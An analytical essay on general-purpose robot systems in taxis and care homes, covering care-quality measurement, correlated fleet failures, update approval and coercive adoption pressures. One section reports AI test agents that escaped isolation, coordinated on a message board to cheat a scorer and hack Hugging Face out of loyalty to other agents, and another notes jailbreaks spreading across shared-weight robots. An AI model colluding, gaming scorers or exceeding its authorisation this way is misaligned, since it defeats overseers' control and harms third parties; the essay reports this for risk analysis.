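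Other researchers have begun to combine movement and object handling. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, describes NavFoM, which covers machines from four-legged robots to cars but only for navigation. It also describes Qwen-VLA, a single model that scored 97.9 per cent on a standard set of arm tasks and 59.6 per cent on a test of following directions. Qwen-VLA's developers found no significant loss from training on several types of robot together. That would let a company avoid the expense of separate models, but the scenario requires joint training to improve performance.

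### What care asks of a machine

Lifting a person is the clearest case of a skill that depends on touch. Learning to grip and balance loads in a warehouse may help a robot somewhat, but a person, unlike a box, can stiffen or grab the robot's arm. The required success rate is also higher than in a factory, where a robot can try again with a nut, because a person may fall during a failed lift. A robot that made 20 lifts a day at 98 per cent, the rate Xiaomi reached with its nut, would fail about once every two and a half days. At 99.9 per cent, Lowfield's 1,000 care robots would still fail about 20 times a day in total.

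Robots that handle patients remain experimental. Reuters reported in February 2025 that AIREC, a 150-kilogram humanoid robot at Waseda University in Tokyo, could roll a man from his back onto his side, as carers do to change an incontinence pad or prevent pressure sores. The professor leading the project expected such robots to be ready for nursing care around 2030.

Washing a resident also involves wet skin and nakedness. A robot that has folded thousands of shirts may handle the towel well, but it hasn't learned how hard to rub an old man's back. Many residents would refuse to let a company keep the recordings that could teach it this.

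Watching for danger has more in common with driving, because both take steady attention and some forecasting. Much of the knowledge needed is also available in text. One test in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* uses real injury records, including one of a three-year-old who put his grandmother's pill in his mouth. The model has to identify poisoning as the likely injury and judge whether telling the grandmother at once would reduce the risk. Spotting the pill during an ordinary afternoon is harder than answering a question about it, and people would soon ignore a robot that raised too many false alarms.

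Conversation may be the first care role a general system can take on, because language carries over so well. *Robot World's Hidden Prize* argues for child-size companion robots on the grounds that today's models understand children's everyday talk badly. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robev and colleagues, 2025) warns that close relationships with robots, especially companion robots, may cause significant social harm. A resident's enjoyment of a conversation is therefore only a partial measure of whether it was good for her.

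Consent matters in all of this work. A taxi passenger gives it by booking a ride. A resident with dementia may agree to a wash in the morning and refuse one in the afternoon just by turning her face away. She must also be able to stop the robot halfway through. Consent to being recorded is separate. Perlo and colleagues note that a mobile robot can monitor people, infer their preferences and supply training data without their informed consent. In a shared room, the people monitored could include a neighbour who never agreed to have a robot there.

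### Care robots in use

Japan has tried care robots for longer than most countries, with mixed results. For his 2023 book *Robots Won't Save Japan*, the anthropologist James Wright observed trials of three robots in a nursing home. Staff stopped using Hug, a lifting machine, after a few days because wheeling it from room to room took time away from residents, and it could lift only a few residents comfortably. Pepper, a humanoid, led exercise sessions, but a care worker had to stand beside it and copy its movements to get residents to join in. Paro, a robotic seal, calmed some people, but one woman became so attached that she would not eat or go to bed without it. Overall, the robots gave staff new tasks and left them less time to talk to residents.

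In their 2021 working paper *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, the economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka found a more favourable effect across many homes. They used variation in regional subsidies to separate the effect of robots from other differences between homes. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and had less difficulty keeping staff. The monthly pay of regular nurses fell, which they interpreted as a sign of a lighter workload, though the nurses may not have welcomed the lower pay. In later work they found that the link with staffing was strongest for monitoring robots, and that homes with robots used fewer physical restraints and their residents had fewer pressure sores.

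The two accounts are reasonably consistent, since a sensor that alerts night staff when a resident leaves her bed saves them a walk, while a machine that lifts or entertains residents may need a staff member beside it. Wright observed one home in detail, but only during short trials, and the economists could measure staffing but not what happened in each room. None of this evidence concerns a fleet of robots that learns from pooled experience, so it is a better guide to how difficult care is than to the limits of future robots.

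Home robots also rely on people, some of whom work out of sight. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything* reports that companies hire people to operate robots directly in laboratories, factories and private homes to produce training data. The robot maker 1X began taking orders for its home robot, NEO, in October 2025, and offered to have its staff guide the robot remotely through chores it could not do alone. When Joanna Stern tried NEO for *The Wall Street Journal* that month, a human operator controlled it throughout the chores. Remote operation lets a stranger see into the buyer's house, and the company pays wages for work that looks automatic.

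Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, describes a "chicken-and-egg problem" in which a robot must be useful before customers will put it to work, but needs experience of that work to become useful. Remote operation is one answer, and skills from another trade could also help. If a company could use warehouse data to get a robot to complete 80 per cent of its tasks in a new trade, operators would need to step in for one task in five, provided they noticed each failure in time.

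### What each sector can learn from

Once the machines are at work, the trades differ in how plainly the results show.

| Event | What the company learns | When |
|---|---|---|
| A taxi hits a cyclist | Impact data, video and probably a police report | Within seconds |
| A warehouse robot drops a parcel | A change in grip force and a missing scan | Within seconds |
| A care robot drops a resident | Impact data and an injury report | Within seconds or hours |
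| A care robot fails to turn a resident in bed | A pressure sore with several possible causes | After hours or days |
| A care robot washes a resident in view of others | Possibly nothing | Possibly never |

*robot [ roh-bot ] (noun)* (2024), a post on the unsolved problems of robotics, argues that engineers cannot reliably improve a robot if they cannot say clearly how well it is doing. Assessing even a simple job like folding laundry takes judgement. People at Physical Intelligence rated the quality of recordings from 1 to 5 and marked the mistakes. The model *π0.7* kept improving as the researchers added poorer recordings if it had this information, but more data could make it worse if it did not.

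Anyone watching a recording can see whether a shirt is neatly folded or a robot has failed to grip a washcloth, but they might not see that the resident being washed was ashamed. Suppose Lowfield's robots give 1,000 washes, 50 of which humiliate the resident, and only five people complain. The company's records would show a 99.5 per cent success rate instead of the true 95 per cent, and the system would train on 45 humiliating washes as examples of good work. Some residents cannot complain because of dementia, and others may be afraid to.

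Training on what the company can measure could then make care worse. *π0.7* is told to work at close to the fastest speed in its recordings, which is sensible for laundry. But if a robot can wash a resident hurriedly in ten minutes or gently in twenty, and neither produces a complaint, a system scored on time and complaints will learn to hurry. A robot scored on falls might learn to discourage residents from getting up, since people who stay in their chairs rarely fall.

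Neglect does leave some traces. Nursing homes can count pressure sores and restraints, as the Japanese research shows, and track weight loss and infections. These signs appear late, and it may be impossible to tell which of several hundred hours of care caused them. Driving has hidden harms too, such as when a cyclist gives up a route because the taxis pass too close, but its worst failures are easy to see.

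Lowfield could pay trained observers to visit, and could ask residents and relatives how each day had gone. If observers judged one in every hundred hours of care, the whole fleet would yield 100 judged hours a day. The taxis log 100 hours about every 86 seconds on average, but none of those hours shows how to preserve a resident's dignity during a bath.

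## Shared faults when one system runs everywhere

A care worker who lifts badly endangers only the residents she looks after, but if Lowfield's care model lifts badly, all 1,000 care robots do too. Copies also share weaknesses, such as an input that bypasses their restrictions, and priorities, such as how much they favour speed over gentleness. Lowfield's taxis and care robots run different student models, but both models learned from the same teacher. If the teacher seldom recognised a person lying on the ground, a taxi might miss a fallen cyclist and a care robot a fallen resident.

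A shared fault is much more dangerous when something sets it off in many machines at the same time, causing them to fail together (correlated failure). Without such a trigger, a fault carried by every car in a fleet might show up only once a year, in one car on one street.

### How correlation changes the odds

Suppose each of N machines has a probability p of failing on a given day. On average, Np machines fail. How far the daily number strays from that average depends on r, the correlation between any two machines. If r is 0, one machine's failure tells you nothing about another's. If r is 1, all the machines fail on the same days. The variance of the number of failures is

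variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

Each machine contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of machines adds r times that amount. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical day lies from the average.

If each of Lowfield's 10,000 taxis has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fault each day, the fleet averages 10 faults a day. A fleet of a million taxis would average 1,000.

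| Correlation (r) | Standard deviation, 10,000 taxis (average 10) | Standard deviation, 1,000,000 taxis (average 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 32 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 32 | 3,161 |
| 1 | 316 | 31,607 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 could mean that nine taxis fail on almost every day and 1,000 fail on one day in a thousand. A manager with enough tow trucks for 20 breakdowns would have more than enough for nearly three years, and then far too few on the day 1,000 taxis failed. A larger fleet would not solve this. If faults were independent, the failure rate would become steadier as the fleet grew, but with r at 0.01 the standard deviation stays at about three times the average however many taxis Lowfield adds.

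### Faults that every car carried

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a unit of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but also hit the pedestrian. Its software mistook the impact for a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian forward. Cruise described the fault in a recall notice to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, 2023). The company needed about three weeks to search its driving records and run simulations because the circumstances were so rare.

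Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. If Lowfield's taxis averaged 15 miles an hour, they would cover 1.5 million miles a day and have such a collision every 7 to 67 days. These collisions would be spread over time, so r would stay low even though every car had the fault.

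A Waymo software update dated 20 August 2025 introduced a shared fault. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid delaying buses and other priority vehicles, and the update changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then wrongly calculated that they were in its way, and drove on while its red lights were still flashing. According to the company's recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature for avoiding delays to buses had not caused this before. A test that covered only the new prediction method could easily have missed the fault.

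### Conditions that reach many cars at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. Waymo had designed the checks when its fleet was smaller.

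The cars could each have worked as designed and still failed together, because they relied on the same staff. Suppose a remote team can answer 50 requests a minute. It can keep up with 40 a minute, but at 80 a minute it falls behind by 30 every minute. After an hour, 1,800 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 36 minutes.

The cars stopped for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times that day, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. People had to move about 60 cars by hand, and one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. An analysis by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which may be difficult for a company whose system treats each car as independent. Axios' *Power outage shows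 the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could cause blockages during an earthquake, flood or fire.

A larger simultaneous failure followed in China. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Some passengers were inside for nearly two hours, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, though police reported no injuries. Singh reports in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that the city's Apollo Go fleet has more than 1,000 driverless cars. Up to a tenth of the fleet failed together, about the same share as on the rare bad day in the Lowfield example.

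A column on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage in Wuhan to a lost connection to the company's cloud servers, which triggered a rule that made each car stop where it was. Stopping may be the safest choice for one car that loses contact on a quiet street, but according to the column, scores of cars stopping on main roads caused severe congestion and several rear-end collisions. The column's explanation of the cause is unconfirmed. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that Baidu had still not published the specific cause or the repair.

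The failure also delayed Baidu's rivals, because China suspended new robotaxi licences and stopped companies from adding driverless cars to their fleets (Semafor, *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure*, 2026). The authorisations were back in force by late July (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, 2026). Apollo Go returned to three Wuhan districts in early August (凤凰网, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营*, 2026).

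Roadworks can also affect several cars at once, because cars on the same route meet the same cones. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the roadworks or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Five Waymo cars had entered closed freeway sections in Phoenix on one day in April.

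| Event | Cars running the system | Known failures | Remedy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise collision, October 2023 | 950 | 1 collision | Driverless fleet paused; update to keep the car still | NHTSA |
| Waymo and school buses, autumn 2025 | 3,067 | 12 traffic citations, no collisions | Update to every car by 17 November | NHTSA |
| Waymo and the power cut, December 2025 | Waymo's San Francisco fleet | Almost 1,600 long stops | Service paused; cars given data on power cuts | Waymo, GSMinfo |
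| Apollo Go in Wuhan, March 2026 | More than 1,000 | At least 100 cars stopped | Service suspended for four months; repair not published | Reuters, Singh, FintecDaily |
| Waymo and roadworks, May 2026 | 3,871 | 7 cars in one day | Update to every car by 29 June | NHTSA |

The table mixes collisions, citations and stops, so it cannot be used to rank the companies by safety. It suggests that the most cars failed at once when they depended on something outside the car, either remote staff or, if the column is right, a cloud server. The formula's r therefore depends on both the weights and the rest of the service.

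### Second opinions from similar systems

Lowfield might try to catch errors by having one system check another. If two fall monitors each miss one fall in 100, and their errors are independent, both will miss only one fall in 10,000. If both run the same weights on the same camera image, they will miss the same falls, so the pair will do no better than one monitor.

Buying the second monitor from another company helps only if it makes different errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has three wrong options, chance would produce a match about a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.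 The study tested language models, so it doesn't show how similar the errors of two makers' robots would be.

Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about institutions, whose failures may become correlated if they depend on the same models or infrastructure. Economists and computer scientists call this dependence algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which one disease can destroy. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan prove that monoculture can do harm even without a sudden shock. In their model, firms hire from the same pool of applicants. If two firms use the same ranking and it wrongly puts a weak applicant near the top, one of them is likely to hire that person. If the second firm used its own judgement instead, it would bring new information and might avoid the mistake.

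Each firm can gain by switching to the more accurate algorithm, yet the two together can hire worse employees than if both had kept their own methods. This result is about choosing from a common list, so it applies more directly to a hospital deciding which patients need a care robot first than to a taxi approaching a junction.

### Agents that joined an attack

Copies can also share a tendency to do things that nobody authorised. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of AI agents, which are programs that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings of a six-day investigation at OpenAI. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates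 AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. Many had been given an impossible task by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat the automatic scorer. At the height of the attack, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents using the message board quickly joined in. In their recorded reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but cited helping the other agents as a reason to join. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

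This is good evidence that large numbers of AI agents can join in unauthorised action without a person directing them, but weaker evidence that shared weights were the cause. The agents ran on at least two models, and they shared a message board and a reason to cheat. The investigators had no comparison group of unrelated models, so they could not separate these influences. The agents on the message board were also a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

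The incident took place entirely in software, so it is not direct evidence about machines in the physical world. A taxi has far fewer possible actions than an agent with hacking tools, and it may have no way to send messages to other taxis. If Lowfield let its robots exchange written notes, they would have such a channel, and Lowfield would need to check the notes for more than factual errors. An owner could misuse a fleet without the machines organising themselves.

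Outsiders could exploit a shared weakness too. Perlo and colleagues report that robots built on language models inherit the models' vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety restrictions. A jailbreak that worked on one of Lowfield's care robots would probably work on the other 999, unless the company detected it and sent out a correction first.

### One repair for the whole fleet

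The main advantage of a shared system is that corrections are easy to send out. A taxi firm that found its human drivers passing stopped school buses would have to retrain them one by one, and some would forget. Waymo changed the behaviour of all its affected cars within two weeks of first sending out the repair.

A shared system can therefore have worse bad days and still cause less harm overall. Suppose 10,000 human taxi drivers each have a two-in-a-thousand chance of a serious error on any day, and their errors are independent. They make about 20 errors a day and 7,300 a year, with little variation. Lowfield's taxis each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fault, so they average 3,650 faults a year. If every error or fault does the same amount of damage, the taxis do half as much damage on average, however correlated their faults are. But 1,000 taxis stalling on one day could block ambulances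 in a way that ten a day for a hundred days would not.

A repair can also fail everywhere. On the day of the flooded-road incident in April 2026, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall in May. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that flooding forced another pause that November.

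Other problems returned as well. The NTSB, the US transport safety board, is examining two school-bus incidents in Austin from January 2026, after Waymo had updated every car. California's freeway ban in November came after three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone, more than four months after the roadworks update. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. These may be new faults that resemble the old ones, but they show why a regulator might want evidence that a repair works, in addition to confirmation that every car has it.

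### Approving a system that keeps changing

Approving a system before release works only if its weights then stay fixed, because an update can introduce a new fault, erase an old skill or pass on corrupted data. Perlo and colleagues argue that current rules for robots are poorly suited to highly autonomous systems that keep learning, and they call for mandatory testing and certification.

Patel, by contrast, thinks it would be a mistake to fix safety rules now, because nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year. Rules based on a single check before release could entrench a method that no longer fits. He also points out that almost all current techniques for making AI behave well assume frozen weights, and he knows of little research on how to guarantee good behaviour while the weights keep changing.

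The monthly or quarterly inspections that Patel prefers would suit a company that updates often, but they could miss short-lived faults. Waymo's school-bus fault was widespread from mid-September to mid-November 2025, so it could have appeared and disappeared between two quarterly inspections. Inspectors could partly solve this by examining how the company tests updates and responds to incidents, instead of testing whichever version is running that day.

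Patel's argument is stronger against rules that assume a particular way of building AI than against rules about results. The Chinese column on the Wuhan failure describes a draft national standard that would require a self-driving system to respond reasonably by itself when its connection or remote help fails. A regulator could apply that rule to any version of the weights, however the company had trained them.

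A stricter regime would require approval for every update. The school-bus case supports this, since a change to one part of the software altered how another part behaved. But waiting for approval would also delay repairs. If approval took 30 days, Waymo's cars could have gone on passing school buses into December. A regulator could reduce this risk by letting companies impose restrictions immediately, as Waymo did after the flood, while requiring approval for any update that gives the machines more freedom.

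Even careful approval would miss very rare faults. A trial long enough to catch a fault that occurs once in 10 million miles would probably take Lowfield's whole taxi fleet 20 days, and by then every taxi would already be running the update.

Staged release limits the damage from faults that testing misses. Lowfield could send an update to 100 taxis for a week, then to 1,000 for another week, and then to all 10,000. If the update causes one fault per 1,000 taxi-days, the company can expect about eight faults in those two weeks, compared with 140 if it had updated the whole fleet at once. It would have about an even chance of seeing a fault in the first week, when only 100 taxis were running the new version. It could then return those taxis to the old weights, though they would lose whatever else the update had taught them.

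This method works less well for rarer faults. If a fault occurred once in 100,000 taxi-days, Lowfield would have only about a 7 per cent chance of seeing it before the full release. Waymo's August 2025 release took until mid-September to reach most of its cars, which suggests that the company staged it. Even so, the first known school-bus incident came on 22 September, after most of the cars had the release.

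No stage of a rollout is likely to coincide with a city-wide power cut or a lost connection to the cloud. The machines must be able to stop safely without help, or people must be close enough to take over. Two night staff in a care home could probably manage if one robot stopped halfway through lifting a resident, but not if ten did so at once.

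## How using the system can stop being a choice

A care home that wants human carers available when its robots fail has to keep employing them. If it lets them go, a resident who hates being bathed by the robot has nobody else to ask. No one has threatened her, and the company that built the robot may never have heard of her. Philosophers disagree about whether someone in her position has been coerced, and the answer affects whether her agreement to the bath counts as consent.

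### Threats and baselines

Someone who drags a man out of a room coerces him by force, without needing him to decide anything. Coercion can also work by threat, as when a robber says "your money or your life" and needs the victim to choose to hand over his wallet. In the encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, Kiener traces most modern discussion of this second kind to a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick.

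In this tradition, a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they accept. Both are judged against what Nozick called the baseline, which can be either what would normally happen or what morally ought to happen. In a robbery the two baselines agree, because people normally do not shoot someone for keeping a wallet, and they ought not to.

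Nozick also imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with what the owner owes the slave. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, so he counted it as a threat. Critics objected that this makes whether something is a threat depend too much on the recipient's preferences.

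The choice of baseline matters more as a technology spreads. Suppose a care home tells a resident that a robot will wash her only if she lets it record the bath. While human carers still wash everyone without recording, refusing leaves her worse off than normal, so the proposal is a threat. Suppose that ten years later every home nearby has the same rule and no human carers, so residents who refuse to be recorded normally get no help. Compared with what normally happens, the same proposal is now an offer. But if she has a right to decent care without a camera, and that right is the baseline, the proposal is a threat both times.

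In a 1987 book, Alan Wertheimer proposed a "two-pronged" moral theory of coercion, in which a proposal coerces only if it is wrongful and the victim is morally entitled to give in. Under the second condition, for example, a man may damage a car to save his arm, but not kill somebody to save his flowers. *Notes to Coercion* adds that Wertheimer thought several baselines useful, depending on what is at issue in the claim. The resident easily meets the second condition, because accepting a bath wrongs nobody. Whether she is coerced therefore depends on whether the home does wrong by offering no human carer.

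Other philosophers want a definition free of moral judgements. They point out that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces the gunman, however justified the officer is. In Serena Olsaretti's version, the test is whether refusing would leave a person unacceptably worse off, judged by an objective list of needs. Joel Feinberg went further and allowed that offers can be coercive. In his example, a millionaire will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother sleeps with him. He uses the illness, which he did not cause, to leave her no acceptable choice.

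According to Kiener, almost all theorists assume that only people or groups, not mere circumstances, can coerce. Writers on employment have long disagreed about this. *Coercive Wage Offers* notes that if only threats coerce, the claim that employers coerce workers into accepting jobs seems plainly false, and that this has led some philosophers to rethink the definition of coercion. Michael Garnett distinguishes two senses of the word. In one, somebody wrongs the victim. In the other, the victim's situation is so constrained that she must accept whatever terms others propose, which is bad for her even if nobody has wronged her. Most of the routes below fit the second sense better.

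### Competition between firms and between states

Two parcel companies each earn 10 million dollars a year with human workers. Lowfield offers robots to both. The table gives each company's yearly profit in millions of dollars, with the first company's listed first.

| | Second keeps human workers | Second uses robots |
|---|---|---|
| First keeps human workers | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| First uses robots | 12, 5 | 8, 8 |

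The first company earns more with robots whatever the second does. It earns 12 million instead of 10 if the second goes without them, and 8 million instead of 5 if the second adopts them. The second company faces the same figures, so both adopt robots and earn 8 million each, although both would prefer the 10 million they earned before. The difference goes to customers through lower prices and to Lowfield through its fees.

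If only one company then went back to human workers, its profit would fall from 8 million to 5 million dollars. Lowfield could therefore raise its annual fee by 2.9 million and keep both customers, who would each earn 5.1 million. Neither company would have adopted robots first at that higher fee, because the first to do so would have earned only 9.1 million.

The trap depends on the payoffs in the bottom right-hand cell. If each company earned 11 million when both used robots, both would be better off than with human workers, and there would be no trap. A real company often cannot tell whether it faces the trap until its rivals have acted.

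Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, applies similar reasoning to whole societies. He set it out in academic work in 2015 and restated it in a February 2025 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Historians of technology had argued that a new technology only opens a door. Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". A group can ignore a useful technology for a while, but if another group gains an advantage from it, the first must eventually adopt it or lose resources to the second. People often anticipate this pressure and adopt the technology before anyone has beaten them, so a historian studying their decisions closely may see only their ideas and ambitions.

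Dafoe's main case is Japan, whose rulers restricted firearms and foreign contact for about two centuries. In 1853 the American Commodore Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. Within about 15 years a new government had begun to modernise the country as fast as it could. Many historians would dispute Dafoe's claim that the Japanese had forgotten how to make guns, since domains kept stocks of them and farmers used them against animals. But his argument depends only on the military gap of 1853, which is not in doubt.

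He also describes how Britain kept small local power stations, which arguably suited its politics, until the cost became too high and it built a national grid. He dates the change to the Second World War, but in 1926 Parliament created the body that built the grid. Cost may therefore explain more of this change than war does, which makes this example the better comparison for taxis and care homes.

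Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot. A country would be unlikely to be invaded for keeping human carers, but it might face higher costs than its neighbours. A government that feared falling behind in robotics would weaken its military could also subsidise robots in civilian jobs to support the industry. Competition works slowly where buyers cannot easily leave, so a publicly funded nursing home in a remote town might resist the pressure for decades.

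Dafoe's critics worry that describing technology as inevitable makes people stop believing they can decide otherwise. An executive who says that competition left no choice may have preferred the cheaper option. In the parcel example, a company close to bankruptcy would have no choice, but one that could survive on 5 million dollars a year would.

### Products that users would rather not have

Individuals can fall into the same trap. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested for it with TikTok and Instagram. Economists usually infer that people benefit from a product if they would pay to keep it. That inference fails if other people's use makes life worse for anyone who goes without the product.

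In the experiment, more than 1,000 American college students said how much they would need to be paid to switch off their accounts for four weeks. The researchers asked first about leaving alone, then about leaving if the researchers were also asking other participants at the same university to leave. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for every participant there to switch off together. To encourage honest answers, the researchers said they would later draw a sum at random and offer it to students whose answers implied they would accept it. The averages come from a later account, *Product market traps in social media* (2026). A minus sign means students would pay to have the platform switched off.

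| What the students valued for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Own account, with others' use unchanged (users) | $55 | $47 |
| Own account, with fewer others using the platform (users) | $39 | $37 |
| The platform's presence on campus (users) | −$24 | −$6 |
| The platform's presence on campus (users and non-users) | −$43 | −$9 |

TikTok users wanted 55 dollars each to quit on their own but would each pay 24 dollars for everyone to quit. Non-users disliked the platforms more than users did, and 83 per cent of those without TikTok would pay something to have it off campus. Among users who wanted a platform gone, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, which 76 per cent gave for Instagram and 40 per cent for TikTok.

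The answers were not entirely consistent. In the experiment, 60 per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on its presence, yet only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, 46 per cent put a negative value on its presence and 57 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. The two questions differ, since someone might welcome a month without TikTok on one campus as a break but not want to abolish it. Students are also especially exposed to social pressure, and Bursztyn and colleagues say the sums probably differ in other groups.

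Only 5 per cent of respondents wished that a maps app, used as a comparison, did not exist. A product can therefore become nearly universal, and inconvenient to refuse, without trapping the people who use it.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of AI. Researchers could start by asking students who use chatbots for coursework how much money they would need to give them up for a term while their classmates kept them, and then how much they would pay for a class-wide ban. If students wanted $100 to stop alone but would pay $30 for everyone to stop, they would be in the same position as the TikTok users. This seems more likely where teachers grade students against one another. A chatbot that explains a proof well may be more like the maps app.

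### An employer's target

An employer under competitive pressure can order its staff to use AI. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, has called effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) cite both examples in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* and follow a milder case in detail.

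In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. He measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code that colleagues review before accepting. Researchers examined 196,212 of them from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

Output per active developer rose 109 per cent, from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month. Little of this rise followed directly from the announcement. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, then kept rising with use. The researchers' main estimate of the gain linked to AI is 46 per cent, after allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant, though these methods may understate a gain that grows with use.

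The sample included 451 developers who started using the tools and 113 who never did. That could mean refusing was possible, but some of the 113 may have left before most of their colleagues began using AI. The study does not report that anyone lost a job for refusing.

A developer who refused to use AI would still have spent much of the day checking code that colleagues' tools had produced. By the end, the company attributed about 90 per cent of its pull requests to AI, and each reviewer handled twice as many as before. Like the students without TikTok, such a developer is burdened by other people's adoption and gets none of the benefit.

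Kiener's entry contrasts "Sleep with me or I will fire you" with "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you". Under Wertheimer's approach, only the first is coercive. An order to use AI is usually like the second, because employers normally have the right to choose their workers' tools. The order is harder to defend if the employer expects workers to match the output of practised users without giving them time to learn, or holds them responsible for errors they have no time to catch.

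### Prices and insurance

An insurer can make human driving expensive without forbidding it. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced that it would charge Tesla owners about half its usual rate for miles driven with the company's Full Self-Driving software, which still required a driver to supervise. This is one insurer's discount for one carmaker's system, and it may not last if claims are higher than expected.

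An insurer that charges 1,000 dollars a year for human driving and 500 for automated driving can describe the difference as a discount for using the software or a penalty for refusing it. Drivers will see a discount as long as they think of 1,000 dollars as normal, but once most people pay 500, it will feel like a penalty, even though nobody's premium has risen.

Whether human drivers' premiums would rise depends on who switches first. Suppose an insurer charges everyone the same price and has 50 careful drivers who cost it $600 a year each and 50 careless ones who cost $1,400, for an average of $1,000. If the careful drivers all switch to automated cars, the premium for the remaining drivers must rise to $1,400. If the careless ones switch instead, it can fall to $600. Automated cars might also avoid some collisions that human drivers would otherwise have caused, which would lower everyone's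 costs.

A home carer who drives an old car between clients may be unable to buy a new one, however large the discount. She then pays more than wealthier drivers for the same journey, but the price difference doesn't pressure her to adopt the system, because she can't adopt it.

### Laws against human driving

A government could go further and ban the alternative. In *When Human Beings Are Like Drunk Robots* (2017), the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argue that human driving should become illegal once driverless cars are clearly safer. A sober human driver would then endanger other people much as a drunk driver does now, and the law already bans drunk driving to protect them.

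The argument for banning human driving is strongest when it concerns people outside the driver's car. Suppose human driving kills ten people per billion miles, four of them outside the driver's car, and automated driving kills two, one of them outside the car. A ban would save eight lives per billion miles: three people outside the car and five drivers or passengers. A driver may claim the right to risk his own life, but he could hardly claim the right to risk the life of a child in the back seat.

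Even if the software is safer on average, the best human drivers may remain safer than it for some time, particularly on snow or farm tracks, where it has little experience. A ban on human driving would also remove the people who could keep traffic moving when a whole fleet stops, as Baidu's taxis did in Wuhan. If only one company's cars met the legal standard, the ban would make every motorist in the country its customer.

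Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, who study the ethics of mixed traffic, argue that engineers should also look for ways to make human driving more like robotic driving. European Union law has taken a small step in this direction by requiring all new cars since July 2024 to have a system that alerts drivers or helps them slow down when they exceed the speed limit, though drivers can override the system. Such systems could prevent many of the deaths that justify a ban while still leaving people free to drive.

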